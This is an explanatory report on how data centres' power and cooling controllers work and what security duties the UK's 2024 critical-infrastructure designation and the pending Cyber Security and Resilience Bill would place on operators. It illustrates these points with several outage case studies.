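# Critical infrastructure status for data centres and the security duties it places on their power and cooling systems

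## What are a data centre's power and cooling controls, and what does critical infrastructure status mean?

A data centre is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the equipment that keeps them running. Email, payments, cloud software and AI models all depend on data centres, and some governments have begun to class them as critical infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The United Kingdom did so in September 2024. The European Union lists data centre services in its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2. The United States has no separate critical sector for them. These positions differ a good deal in legal effect, which the word "critical" tends to obscure.

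Customers never see the computers that run a data centre's electricity and cooling. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT). The definition in the University of Toronto's *Operational technology security guidelines* (2024) covers "programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment", including building automation and door controls. O'Brien (2025), in *OT security*, a note for the data centre advisory body Uptime Institute, names the main types that data centres use. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects readings from many controllers and lets an operator send commands from a screen. A building management system (BMS) does a similar job for cooling, ventilation and related plant.

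### From the grid to the racks

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a power distribution design that favours no manufacturer. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (banks of large circuit breakers) divides the supply among feeders, each serving one block of the building. Each block has another transformer, a low-voltage switchboard, a standby generator, an automatic transfer switch, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) with batteries, and a dozen power distribution units that split the current among the server racks. With blocks of 2.5 megawatts (MW), a data centre with 100 MW of computing needs 40 generators, 160 UPS modules and 480 distribution units. At 500 MW, it needs 200, 800 and 2,400 respectively, excluding spares.

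Nearly all of this equipment has its own controller. Protective relays in the substation and switchgear measure current and voltage, and trip the breakers when they detect a fault. Electronics inside the UPS switch the load to the batteries. The transfer switch's controller moves the load from the mains to the generator, and on some sites a central PLC starts the generators and operates the breakers for the whole facility. Many distribution units have networked meters. Staff oversee the chain through SCADA or power-monitoring software, which, O'Brien notes, may also connect to an outside energy supplier's systems.

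When the mains fails, the UPS batteries take the load immediately, the generators start, and the transfer switch connects them. In a traditional data centre, the UPS typically has to last only a few seconds before the generators take over for hours, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Some newer designs replace the central UPS with a battery unit in every rack. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this could save about 10% of the energy used in power delivery. It also moves battery backup from one plant room to many small devices.

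On 20 October 2026, a failure at one step in that sequence caused an outage at a Google site in the UK. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site had two mains feeds, A and B, a bank of diesel generators, and batteries that could last about five minutes. Staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs. At 06:53 a cable fault outside the site cut feed A, and the PLC should then have started the generators. But its voltage sensors were on the grid side of the open breaker, where feed B was still live, and its program did not check whether the breaker was closed. The sensors therefore detected a live supply, and the PLC sent no start signal. A backup PLC ran identical logic, so it did not start the generators either. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the PLC blocked that too. The servers lost power at about 07:00, and most customers' machines were not running again until after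 13:00. The cause was a configuration error, not an attack, but anyone able to rewrite that program could have caused the same outage on purpose, and duplicate hardware would not have prevented it.

### From the chips to the outside air

Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. In an air-cooled hall, air handlers blow chilled air towards the fronts of the racks. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites the usual engineering guideline, which is to keep that air below 27°C. Dense AI racks give off more heat than air can easily carry, so many newer sites pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips. A coolant distribution unit circulates the liquid and passes its heat to the building's water loop. Pumps carry that water to chillers or cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) notes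 that many AI sites use air and liquid together.

The cooling system has controllers at several points. At the rack, a controller opens and closes a valve that sets the flow of coolant. Opening a valve too fast in a shared loop can cause a pressure surge that exceeds the pipes' rating, according to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026). The coolant distribution unit has a controller for its pumps and supply temperature, and the air handlers have controllers for their fans. A chiller controller starts and stops the chillers and signals the water pumps. The BMS sets targets for all these controllers and raises alarms.

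A cooling failure acts more slowly than a power failure, but it can also shut down a data centre. On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop disturbed the supply to a building in the Netherlands that another company runs for Google, and a chiller controller went offline. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the chillers still had power, but the water pumps did not restart without the controller's signal, and the chillers shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had put the backup cooling out of service. About two hours after the voltage drop, the hall reached 44°C, and Google went on to switch off every machine it could still access. To fix the problem, someone switched the pumps from automatic to manual control.

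Operators manage these controls separately from the servers, usually with different people. Customers or IT staff look after the servers, while facilities engineers look after the plant, with help from contractors and from equipment makers who often connect remotely. Donovan and Hargraves, in *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, advise putting the OT on a separate network. The split exists partly because a controller may stay in service for a decade or more, and partly because staff can't casually restart a device that is running the cooling to install a software update. The separation is looser than it used to be, because the same controllers now send data to IT management tools and vendors' cloud services. Losing the controls stops the computing because servers can't run without the power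 and cooling they regulate. If the power fails, the servers shut down when the batteries run out. If the cooling fails, they have somewhat longer, but the chips slow down as they overheat, and then the machines shut themselves off or staff shut them down to protect the hardware.

### Four kinds of data centre

*Data centres*, a briefing for British members of parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), sorts the buildings by ownership and use. An enterprise data centre belongs to one organisation, which runs it for its own use. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents space to customers, who install their own servers and rely on the operator for power and cooling. Hyperscale data centres are the very large sites of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AI data centres house the specialised chips that AI development needs.

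Data centres differ enormously in size. Challa and colleagues report that enterprise sites have typically needed only a few megawatts. CyrusOne's CHI2, a colocation building in Aurora, Illinois, will have a capacity of 58.4 MW when fully built out, according to the directory Data Center Map. The House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2025), an earlier edition of the MPs' briefing, puts hyperscale sites at over 100 MW. The largest AI sites are now ten times that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW of power capacity for computing, Colossus 2 about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, compared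 with roughly 2,000 MW for all the data centres in the UK. It bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Power figures for data centres differ in what they count. Epoch AI's figures cover only the computing equipment. To estimate a whole facility's peak demand, the group multiplies them by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. At New Carlisle, this would add some 200 MW for cooling and electrical losses. The UK's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill uses rated IT load, which is the power supplied to the installed IT equipment in normal operation.

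The four kinds also overlap. The House of Commons Library points out that a colocation building can be hyperscale in size and full of AI chips. On these definitions, a company that trains its own models in its own building has an AI data centre that closely resembles an enterprise one. The overlap matters because legislators use some of these categories to decide who the law covers.

### Label, listing and duty

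News reports use "critical infrastructure" for three different things, and a data centre can have one without the others.

A policy label is a government's announcement that it regards a sector as critical, as the UK did with data centres in 2024. A label may bring official attention and help in an emergency, but it need not oblige an operator to do anything. Nearly a year after the designation, the House of Commons Library reported that the UK had no formal definition of a data centre and did not require operators to register with any regulator. A label can also qualify operators for benefits. Clark and colleagues explain that, under the voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, the UK government offers quicker access to grid connections to data centres that it counts as "strategic" and that meet its tests.

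A listing in a law is firmer. The legislature names a type of service or facility that a statute covers, often with a size threshold. NIS2 lists data centre service providers, and the UK Bill would list data centres if Parliament passed it. But a listing mostly settles who the law covers, and the obligations may not apply yet. Ministers may first have to write detailed regulations, and each EU member state has to put a directive into national law before its regulator can hold a company to it.

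An enforceable duty exists when an identifiable organisation must do a particular thing, such as assess the risks to its control systems or report an incident, and a public authority can act if it does not, for example by inspecting, ordering repairs or imposing a fine. Of the three, only an enforceable duty can make it a legal requirement to secure a chiller controller, and only if the duty covers building plant as well as IT systems.

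Private contracts also create obligations. People in the industry told Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, that operators typically have to compensate customers after an outage. Some leases let tenants leave after repeated failures. These incentives are probably stronger day to day than many regulations. But the customer decides how to use these remedies and may prefer a discount to a repair, and the public has no say in that decision.

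### Who could hold the duty

A duty must also be assigned to someone, and a single site may have half a dozen candidates. On 28 November 2025, for example, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME had sold the data centre to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased it back, and CyrusOne belongs to two investment firms, KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners. Bloomberg reports in *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) that site staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze. The markets were down for more than ten hours, although the building never lost power. CME answered to its clients for the interruption even though it did not run the cooling.

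The owner of a building may be an investor with no engineers on site. The colocation operator usually runs the power and cooling plant, so it is the obvious party to regulate. A cloud provider runs the controls in buildings it operates itself, but it can also be a customer in a building that another company operates. In the Netherlands, Google was a customer of the company whose chiller controller failed, and Google's own customers were one step further removed from the controls.

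An AI company may be a tenant in the same sense. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. If a law required such a tenant to secure the cooling, the tenant could comply only by writing terms into its contract and trying to enforce them.

Equipment vendors and energy companies can also control the equipment without owning or renting any of the building. Vendors write and maintain much of the software in the controllers, and after the UK outage they worked with site staff to reconfigure the PLC. Some sites now take electricity from generators next door. The UK will let data centres it considers "exceptionally strategic" use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Where a separate energy company runs those turbines, the first controller in the power chain belongs to a firm that may not count as a data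 centre operator.

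## What did the UK's 2024 designation change by itself?

On 12 September 2024, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced that the government now classed data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI), the first new CNI designation since space and defence joined the list in 2015. The government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* (2024), gave security as one reason. Data centres hold NHS and financial records, and Kyle pointed to the CrowdStrike incident of that summer, which disrupted software at 60% of GP practices. This was a poor example, because a faulty software update caused the incident and no data centre had failed. The other reason was investment. The government presented the new status as a reassurance to builders, and on the same day it welcomed a proposal for a £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire.

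Chris Bryant, the minister for data, set out the risks more fully in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), citing cyber and physical attacks, floods and heatwaves. The designation covers both data centre buildings and cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Bryant placed both within the existing Communications sector, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). However, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security, says on its web page *Contact Us* that there are 13 sectors but lists 14, with data centres as a separate sector. The discrepancy has no legal consequence because the list is administrative.

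### The test for CNI and the benefits of the status

According to NPSA, a site, system or network is CNI if its loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, taking casualties and economic and social effects into account. It also qualifies if its loss could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. A lead government department identifies the assets in its sector that meet this test, so adding data centres to the list does not make every data centre a critical asset.

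Some sites already had critical infrastructure status before 2024 because of the work their tenants did there. The trade body techUK pointed out in its *Response to the Department for Science, Innovation, and Technology Consultation* (2024) that this makes a site's status depend on its customers, who may leave, and that an operator may not know its building qualifies unless a tenant says so.

Kyle promised the sector a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats. The team would also give operators priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordinate the emergency services during an incident. An earlier government consultation, DSIT's *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), had described how officials enter CNI assets in a secure database to find places where one failure would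 cause others. Owners can expect more scrutiny as well as more support.

For the power supply, the most useful benefit of designation may be an exemption from rolling blackouts, which the press release did not mention. The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'* (2024) lists this exemption among the things the sector now has. It reports that in autumn 2022 the government's worst-case plan for a gas shortage included rolling blackouts, and that CNI sectors such as telecoms would have been exempt but data centres would not. TechUK had also raised priority access to fuel, which matters to a site running on diesel generators. Both are advantages in a national shortage, but they affect only the supply of electricity and fuel to a site and do not protect the controllers inside it.

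No operator had to change anything. Industry representatives told The Record that the announcement was more a statement of intent, and Bryant's statement contains no duties. In its factsheet on data centres, updated in March 2026, the government acknowledges that there are "currently no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience". The UK Bill would create some, but Parliament had not finished with it by late November 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A colocation company that had no regulatory duty to secure its chillers before Kyle's announcement therefore still had none more than two years later.

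### The rules that applied anyway

Some data centre companies had duties under other laws. The most important of these laws is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), the UK's cross-sector cybersecurity law for essential services. They apply to cloud providers above a size threshold, which DSIT gives as more than 50 staff and €10 million in turnover or assets. These providers must manage risks to the systems behind their services. DSIT interprets this to include risks to data centres they own and, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to those where they lease space.

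The cloud provider is therefore responsible for dealing with a failing chiller if it could bring down the cloud service. But the duty comes from providing the service, so if the provider is a tenant, the landlord who runs the chiller has no duty to the regulator. If the tenants were all retailers and law firms, the regulations would not apply to the cooling at all.

Other laws had similar limits. Telecoms law covers the data centres that network operators run for their own networks. Enterprise data centres came under the rules that governed their owners, such as the NIS Regulations, which apply to operators of essential services in sectors such as energy and health. The national security investment rules in *Schedule 9 Data infrastructure* cover companies that store or process data under contract for public authorities. These rules govern who may acquire such a company and don't cover the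 maintenance of its generators.

Data centre security therefore still depended mostly on contracts and voluntary standards. TechUK told the government that most operators' contracts already require certification to recognised standards, with annual audits. DSIT and the security agencies had inspected a sample of data centres whose operators volunteered, and found generally high standards, with gaps and inconsistencies.

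DSIT also explained why contracts can leave gaps in protection even when everyone keeps to them. A colocation operator may install the protection its customers ask for, but no single customer has reason to pay for protection against the combined losses of all customers. The operator may also treat events beyond a certain severity as force majeure, for which the contract excuses it, and conclude that preparing for them isn't worth the money. DSIT was particularly worried about events that affect many sites at once, such as heatwaves.

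### The heatwave of July 2022

The government's main example is a heatwave in July 2022. London reached a record 40.3°C on 19 July, and two data centres belonging to Guy's and St Thomas' NHS trust failed that afternoon. The trust's *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident* (2023) is a candid account of what happened.

The first high-temperature alert at Guy's Hospital came at 11:29, when the room reached 26°C. At 12:18 an air conditioning unit shut down because its internal pressure was too high, and 17 more such shutdowns followed over 40 minutes. Staff had no plan for cooling the condensers, the outdoor units that release the heat, and then had trouble finding a water supply. By 14:16 the room, normally 20°C, was at 50.3°C.

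Staff at St Thomas' Hospital had planned to hose down the condensers, but a broken connector delayed them until 13:30. At 13:28 they had lost their remote view of conditions in the room, because the monitoring software ran on the storage system that was about to fail. Many of the room's disks failed even though it stayed below the manufacturer's limit of 40°C. The trust suspects a combination of heat, very dry air and old equipment. Each data centre was the other's backup, a sensible precaution against fire that gave little protection against weather affecting both.

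Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 17:20, but the hospitals took weeks to recover. The failure disrupted 371 IT systems, including those for patient records, prescribing and ordering tests, and clinicians switched to paper. In the two worst weeks, the trust received 64% of its usual July referrals, admitted 71% of its usual planned surgical patients and carried out 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. Other hospitals took in some transplant, heart and vascular patients. By January 2023 the trust had identified one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm. It spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology services, including recovering data from damaged disks. That figure excludes the cost of the lost clinical work.

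The trust found no sign of an attack, and it already knew about several of the causes. In 2018 a contractor had advised moving the condensers at St Thomas' because air did not flow well around them. The trust took other measures but did not move the condensers. Its own IT department looked after the rooms, one company serviced the air conditioning and another managed the computing equipment. The trust described this division of responsibilities as "complex and confusing".

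The case is an awkward argument for regulating the data centre industry, because the trust owned both data centres and ran them in its own hospitals. The government's factsheet describes them as "serving an NHS trust", which suggests outside suppliers. DSIT's 2023 proposals would have left out enterprise data centres like these, and the UK Bill would cover them only from 10 MW upwards. Four air conditioners cooled the whole of the Guy's data centre, so it was almost certainly far smaller than that. The trust was also already subject to the NIS Regulations as a healthcare provider, and health had been a CNI sector for years, but neither led the trust to move the condensers. The case does show how much damage a few hours without cooling can do, and that the damage can last weeks longer than the cooling failure.

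### From consultation to announcement

DSIT's December 2023 consultation, opened under the previous Conservative government, treated CNI status separately from legal duties. Its main proposal was a statutory framework for data centres that serve outside customers. Operators would register, take baseline security measures and report significant incidents to a regulator. The consultation asked for views on CNI status in a chapter on voluntary measures. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 granted the status within ten weeks and left the duties for a later bill.

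DSIT had some evidence that building controls were a weak point. In 2022 it asked industry and outside experts for their views, and respondents said that the security of operational technology (OT) had lagged behind IT security. They also wanted suppliers of industrial control systems to improve their practices. Some operators reported that most data centres were not equipped for temperatures above 38°C. Operators still thought they had largely dealt with the risks at their own sites, but research institutes and consultancies tended to disagree. DSIT reported these opinions without assessing them.

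DSIT put the cost of outages for the industry in the "low single-digit billions" of pounds a year, an estimate the government repeated in the 2026 factsheet. The estimate is less reliable than it looks. DSIT assumed that data centre faults cause half of all cloud outages and that the cost of an outage rises in proportion to its length, though it admitted that the second assumption is untrue. The estimate also excludes ransomware and data theft, so it is little help in judging what better cybersecurity would be worth.

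Industry body techUK was sceptical. It replied that most of its members saw no unaddressed risk, and complained that DSIT had not shared the analysis behind its claim. It doubted that CNI status would make data centres more secure, and expected that the government would have to spend heavily on writing and enforcing new rules. Its main technical argument was that a properly designed service survives the loss of a whole site because a copy runs somewhere else. This is partly right, but the second site can be too close to the first, as it was at Guy's and St Thomas'.

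Seven months later techUK and the operator Equinix both welcomed the designation, which techUK called "pivotal". The tone was warmer probably in part because the new status came without the duties that techUK had objected to.

### Can the label improve security on its own?

In its press release, the government claimed that CNI status would make data less likely to be compromised in outages, attacks and bad weather, and would deter criminals. The Record asked how the deterrence would work and got no answer. It is hard to see how it would, because the designation did not change the penalties for an attack, and an extortionist may prefer a victim that can't tolerate downtime. Health was already on the CNI list in August 2022, when ransomware hit Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS. Guy's and St Thomas', still recovering from the heatwave, did not get the affected patient record systems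 back until December. One attack doesn't prove that the status never deters anyone, but the government has offered no example of it doing so.

There is a stronger case that the designation improved warnings. If the NCSC learns of a flaw in a widely used cooling controller, a team that knows the operators can alert them quickly. A conscientious operator will act on the alert, but others may ignore it, and none has to tell the government what it did. DSIT had blamed gaps in its evidence on the lack of any legal duty to report, and the designation did not create one.

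In an emergency, officials can help hospitals and banks cope with the consequences of a data centre failure, but they can't arrive in time to prevent it. The batteries in Google's UK outage could last only minutes, and the disks at St Thomas' were failing within an hour of the first attempts to cool them. Prevention depends on work done months earlier, such as testing the generator controls or moving a condenser, and CNI status doesn't require anyone to do it. Eighteen months after the announcement, the government still described the sector in its factsheet as "exposed to disruption or compromise".

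In November 2025, a minister cited the designation in Parliament to support new planning rules (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*). Developers can now opt to have the Secretary of State decide on a data centre instead of the local planning authority, as Clark and colleagues explain.

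## What would the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill require?

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would give British data centre operators their first general legal duty to secure the computers that run their power and cooling. It would amend the NIS Regulations so that running a data centre above a certain size counts as an essential service, alongside electricity supply and healthcare.

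The Bill is close to becoming law. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's web page *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The House of Lords gave it a second reading on 14 July and examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September. Business Quarter reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made its own changes, which the Lords will consider on 7 December. The Bill cannot receive Royal Assent until both Houses agree on the text. Even then, its data centre provisions will not apply until ministers bring them into force.

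The bill originally made the Technology Secretary and Ofcom, the communications regulator, joint regulators of data centres, and older commentary still describes that arrangement. In February 2026 the government proposed making Ofcom the sole regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), and the government's March 2026 factsheet lists only Ofcom.

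### From the legal definition to the chiller controller

The Bill would regulate power and cooling systems as part of a data centre service. As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) defines that service as the provision of a physical structure that contains "an area for the housing, connection and operation of relevant IT equipment" and provides "supporting infrastructure" for that equipment. Supporting infrastructure serves one or more of four purposes: supplying electricity, controlling the environment, keeping the site and its IT equipment secure, and keeping them resilient. Environmental control includes heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and the control of dust, humidity and flames.

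The Bill leaves unclear whether an operator must protect the computer that runs the cooling. The security duty applies to the "network and information systems" on which the service relies, which sounds like office IT, and the definition of a data centre does not mention controllers or building management systems. An operator's lawyer would have to work out the answer from the older regulations.

Under Part 1 of the NIS Regulations, a network and information system can be a communications network, the data it carries, or any device or group of connected or related devices that processes digital data automatically under the control of a program. A chiller controller meets this definition because it runs a stored program that takes readings from temperature and flow sensors and sends out commands. It does not need an internet connection or a place on the IT department's network to qualify. The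 pump that the controller starts is not an information system, and neither is an old electromechanical thermostat.

The duty also depends on whether the data centre service relies on the controller. The Dutch cooling failure of July 2026 is good evidence that it can, because the water pumps did not restart without the controller's signal. It would not matter if a contractor maintained the controller or a landlord owned it.

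The regulations define the risks an operator must protect the controller against more broadly than hacking. Security means a system's ability to resist actions that compromise its data or the services it provides, but a risk is "any reasonably identifiable circumstance or event having a potential adverse effect" on that security. An intruder who rewrites a generator controller's program is clearly such a risk. The configuration error that stopped the generators at Google's UK site probably is too, since someone could have found it by testing the controller with one breaker open.

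A cooling controller therefore falls under the duty, and an operator would struggle to defend leaving it out of its risk assessment. The duty is less clear for purely mechanical failures, such as the one at Aurora in 2025, which was caused by badly drained cooling towers. Nobody has suggested that the control system was at fault there. The regulations also require operators to prevent and limit the impact of incidents, with a view to keeping the service running, but this duty too covers only incidents that affect the security of information systems. A company could argue that draining a cooling tower is ordinary maintenance and outside Ofcom's remit, at least until the servers begin to overheat.

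### Which data centres, and which company

The bill would cover data centres that serve outside customers and have a rated IT load of at least 1 MW. The threshold for enterprise data centres would be 10 MW. One megawatt is small by current standards, so the bill would cover most commercial colocation sites, but it would leave out many hospital, university and company server rooms.

The Bill as introduced and the official factsheet describe rated IT load differently. The Bill defines it as the maximum electrical power available for the IT equipment housed in the data centre, while the factsheet describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. Suppose a new building can supply 3 MW to its racks, but its first tenants' servers use only 0.8 MW. The building is already an essential service under the Bill's definition, but may not become one under the factsheet's description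 until more tenants arrive.

The Bill and the factsheet also define an enterprise site differently. Under the Bill as introduced, it is a data centre that a company owns or manages and whose sole purpose is to supply IT services for that company's undertaking. The factsheet mentions only sites that serve their owner's needs. A whole building that a firm leases for its own servers fits the Bill's definition better than the factsheet's.

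The Bill as introduced does not clearly exclude smaller server rooms or buildings that weren't designed as data centres, although *Regulating data centres*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that it does. The Bill defines a structure to include part of a building, regardless of what the building was designed for, so a converted warehouse floor with 2 MW of customers' servers would seem to be covered. A structure can also be a group of structures, which should prevent an operator from avoiding regulation by dividing a campus into small halls. The Bill does not specify how close together the buildings must be.

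The Bill would cover government data centres, with two exemptions. The first is for services that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ provide themselves. The second is for commercial services that hold secret or top secret material for the government, but only "to the extent that" they handle it. For example, the operator of a colocation site with one hall for secret material and nine ordinary halls would still have to secure the chillers that cool the nine.

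The duty falls on the company that provides the data centre service, whether or not it is established in the UK. In most colocation buildings, this will be the colocation operator. A customer that only rents racks does not provide the structure, so it would not have this duty. The definition is unclear when an investor lets an entire building, including its plant, to a single operating company, because both could be said to provide a physical structure.

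### Size against importance

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment that Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, tabled in August. It would have added a second way to bring data centres under the regime. A data centre of any size would qualify if Ofcom considered that an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or the daily functioning of society. Ofcom would have to look in particular at the site's customers and its connections with essential services.

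Megawatts measure how much electricity a data centre's servers can use, which is only loosely related to what the servers do. A 900-kilowatt building where dozens of telecoms networks exchange traffic could matter far more to the country than a 20-megawatt data centre that stores rarely used backups.

The government defends capacity as a proxy for a site's importance. The minister told the Commons committee in February that the thresholds were meant to catch the sites whose disruption could do most damage without burdening smaller operators. In a debate on the Bill recorded by Westminster Brief, the government also described its approach as regulating "only where we must". A size test is also easier to apply, because an operator can read the figure off its own electrical drawings, whereas a site's importance depends on its tenants, who may change. According to the factsheet, ten operators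 earn 80% of the revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity, so a size test reaches most of the industry through a few companies.

The NIS Regulations already let a regulator designate an operator below the threshold, which narrows the disagreement. The regulator must conclude that an incident would probably have significant disruptive effects, after considering factors such as the number of users and how far other sectors depend on the service. The Bill's registration clause explicitly provides for data centre operators designated in this way. Ofcom could therefore designate the operator of the 900-kilowatt building without Kidron's amendment, though her wording would direct Ofcom more explicitly to consider customers and connections. Under either power, Ofcom would first have to find the site, because operators below the threshold have no duty to register.

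### Registration and the security duty

An operator above the threshold would count as an operator of essential services without a decision from Ofcom. It would have three months to supply its name, its registered or principal office, its directors' names and its contact details, and seven days to report any change. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) records the minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling the committee that this would help regulators to monitor their sector. The list in the Bill as introduced is a limited basis for monitoring, because it omits each site's location and capacity, and who makes and maintains its controls. Ministers could add to the list, and Ofcom could demand more information from individual operators.

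The central duty is to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical and organisational measures to manage risks to the systems on which the service relies. The level of security must suit the risk, taking account of the state of the art. Under this deliberately general standard, the operator first decides what is proportionate, and Ofcom can disagree afterwards. A 1.5 MW regional site and a 200 MW campus would have the same legal duty but could not reasonably take the same measures. Regulators in other sectors use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), a list of security outcomes, for detail.

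Many operators would prefer a checklist. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment under which firms that met a recognised standard would be presumed to have met the corresponding duty. The recognised standards would have included ISO/IEC 27001, which is widely used for managing information security. The amendment sensibly limited the presumption to systems within the standard's scope. Companies choose what their ISO 27001 certificates cover, so a certificate for the IT network would not have shown that the building management system complied.

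### Reporting failures and near misses

The Bill sets a wider test for reportable incidents at data centres than at other essential services. A hospital or water company would have to report an incident that had affected, or was affecting, the systems behind its service if the impact was, or was likely to be, significant. A data centre operator would also have to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact on its information systems, on the continuity of its service or in some other way.

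The reference to continuity matters for power and cooling. The government says in the factsheet that it wants to capture disruptions "even when network systems aren't directly affected". The frozen cooling towers at Aurora would have been reportable under this test, but the security duty probably would not have required anyone to drain them. The reporting duty is therefore probably wider than the duty to prevent failures, and Ofcom could learn about a type of mechanical fault that it has little power to make operators fix.

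Within 24 hours of first becoming aware of the incident, the operator must send Ofcom an initial notification with its name, the service affected and brief details. Within 72 hours of that point, it must send a full notification covering the timing, nature and impact of the incident, as far as it knows them, and any incident at another regulated organisation that caused it. Copies go to the NCSC, which the ICO's *Key concepts and definitions* identifies as the national incident response team.

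The Bill's 72-hour deadline for a full notification is often too short to find out why a control system failed. After Google's UK outage, the most useful finding for other operators was that a flaw had kept the generator controller from detecting the power cut. The Bill as introduced did not require a later final report. Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, proposed one that would be due one month after the full notification and include the likely root cause.

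Ofcom and the NCSC could pass on what they learned to other regulated organisations to prevent similar incidents. If they decided the public should know, they could publish information themselves, or Ofcom could order the operator to do so.

After its full report, the operator would also have to identify the customers that the incident had probably harmed, give them the relevant details and, according to Business Quarter, keep them informed as events develop. This would benefit colocation tenants, whose rights to information now depend on their contracts. The Bill as introduced required operators to notify customers only as soon as reasonably practicable, whereas Harding wanted them to do so within 24 hours and to include advice on what customers could do.

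### Does "could have had" go too far?

Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, tabled an amendment to delete "could have had" from the data centre test. A companion amendment would have narrowed the general definition of an incident from events "capable of having" an adverse effect to those likely to have one. Her stated aim was consistency with the likelihood tests elsewhere in the Bill, but the phrase also raises a practical concern about over-reporting.

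The worry about over-reporting is reasonable. Whenever the mains supply dips and the batteries take over, an outage could have happened. This may occur several times a year at a large site, where generators, pumps and chillers also develop faults that spare units cover. If an operator reported every such event, Ofcom would receive a great many reports of backup equipment working as intended.

The government replies in the factsheet that near misses give early warning of risks, that international standards also include them, and that the word "significant" keeps the burden proportionate. Some peers wanted to go further, and Harding proposed that every regulated organisation should report near misses, cyber threats and minor incidents within 72 hours.

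The government has the stronger argument in principle, because most of the evidence about backup systems comes from near misses. If a generator fails to start and the mains happens to return after three minutes, customers notice nothing, but the operator has learned that its protection does not work. But "significant" is not a sufficient test on its own, because the potential impact of losing power to a data centre is always significant, even when the actual risk was tiny. It would be more useful to distinguish events in which the protection worked as designed from those in which it failed and luck prevented an outage. Ministers could make this distinction in secondary legislation, where they intend to set out the factors for judging significance.

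### Inspection, fines and directions

According to the factsheet, Ofcom would be able to demand information, interview staff, enter premises and inspect the infrastructure, so an inspector could examine the plant room as well as the paperwork. If Ofcom found a breach, it could issue a formal notification, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while the breach continued. The Bill would also give regulators wider powers to recover their costs through charges.

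As introduced, the Bill capped fines for more serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and for lesser ones at £10 million or 2%. The existing maximum under the NIS Regulations is £17 million, a small sum for a large cloud company. According to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*, the government wanted penalties comparable with those in data protection law. Baronesses Morgan, Kidron and Ludford proposed personal fines for senior executives whose neglect led to a breach.

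Part 4 of the Bill would separately allow the Technology Secretary to direct a regulated organisation to act if a threat to its information systems put national security at risk. For example, the minister could order an operator to cut off remote access to a cooling controller that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting. The direction would override conflicting duties elsewhere in the regime, and Ofcom could be tasked with monitoring compliance. As introduced, the Bill set a higher maximum fine for disobeying a direction, at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover.

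### When a vendor becomes a critical supplier

An operator has limited control over weaknesses in a vendor's own systems. The Bill would let Ofcom designate a company as a critical supplier, wherever it is based, which would bring it directly under regulation. This could apply, for example, to a manufacturer that sells UPS units to dozens of British data centres and monitors them through its own cloud service.

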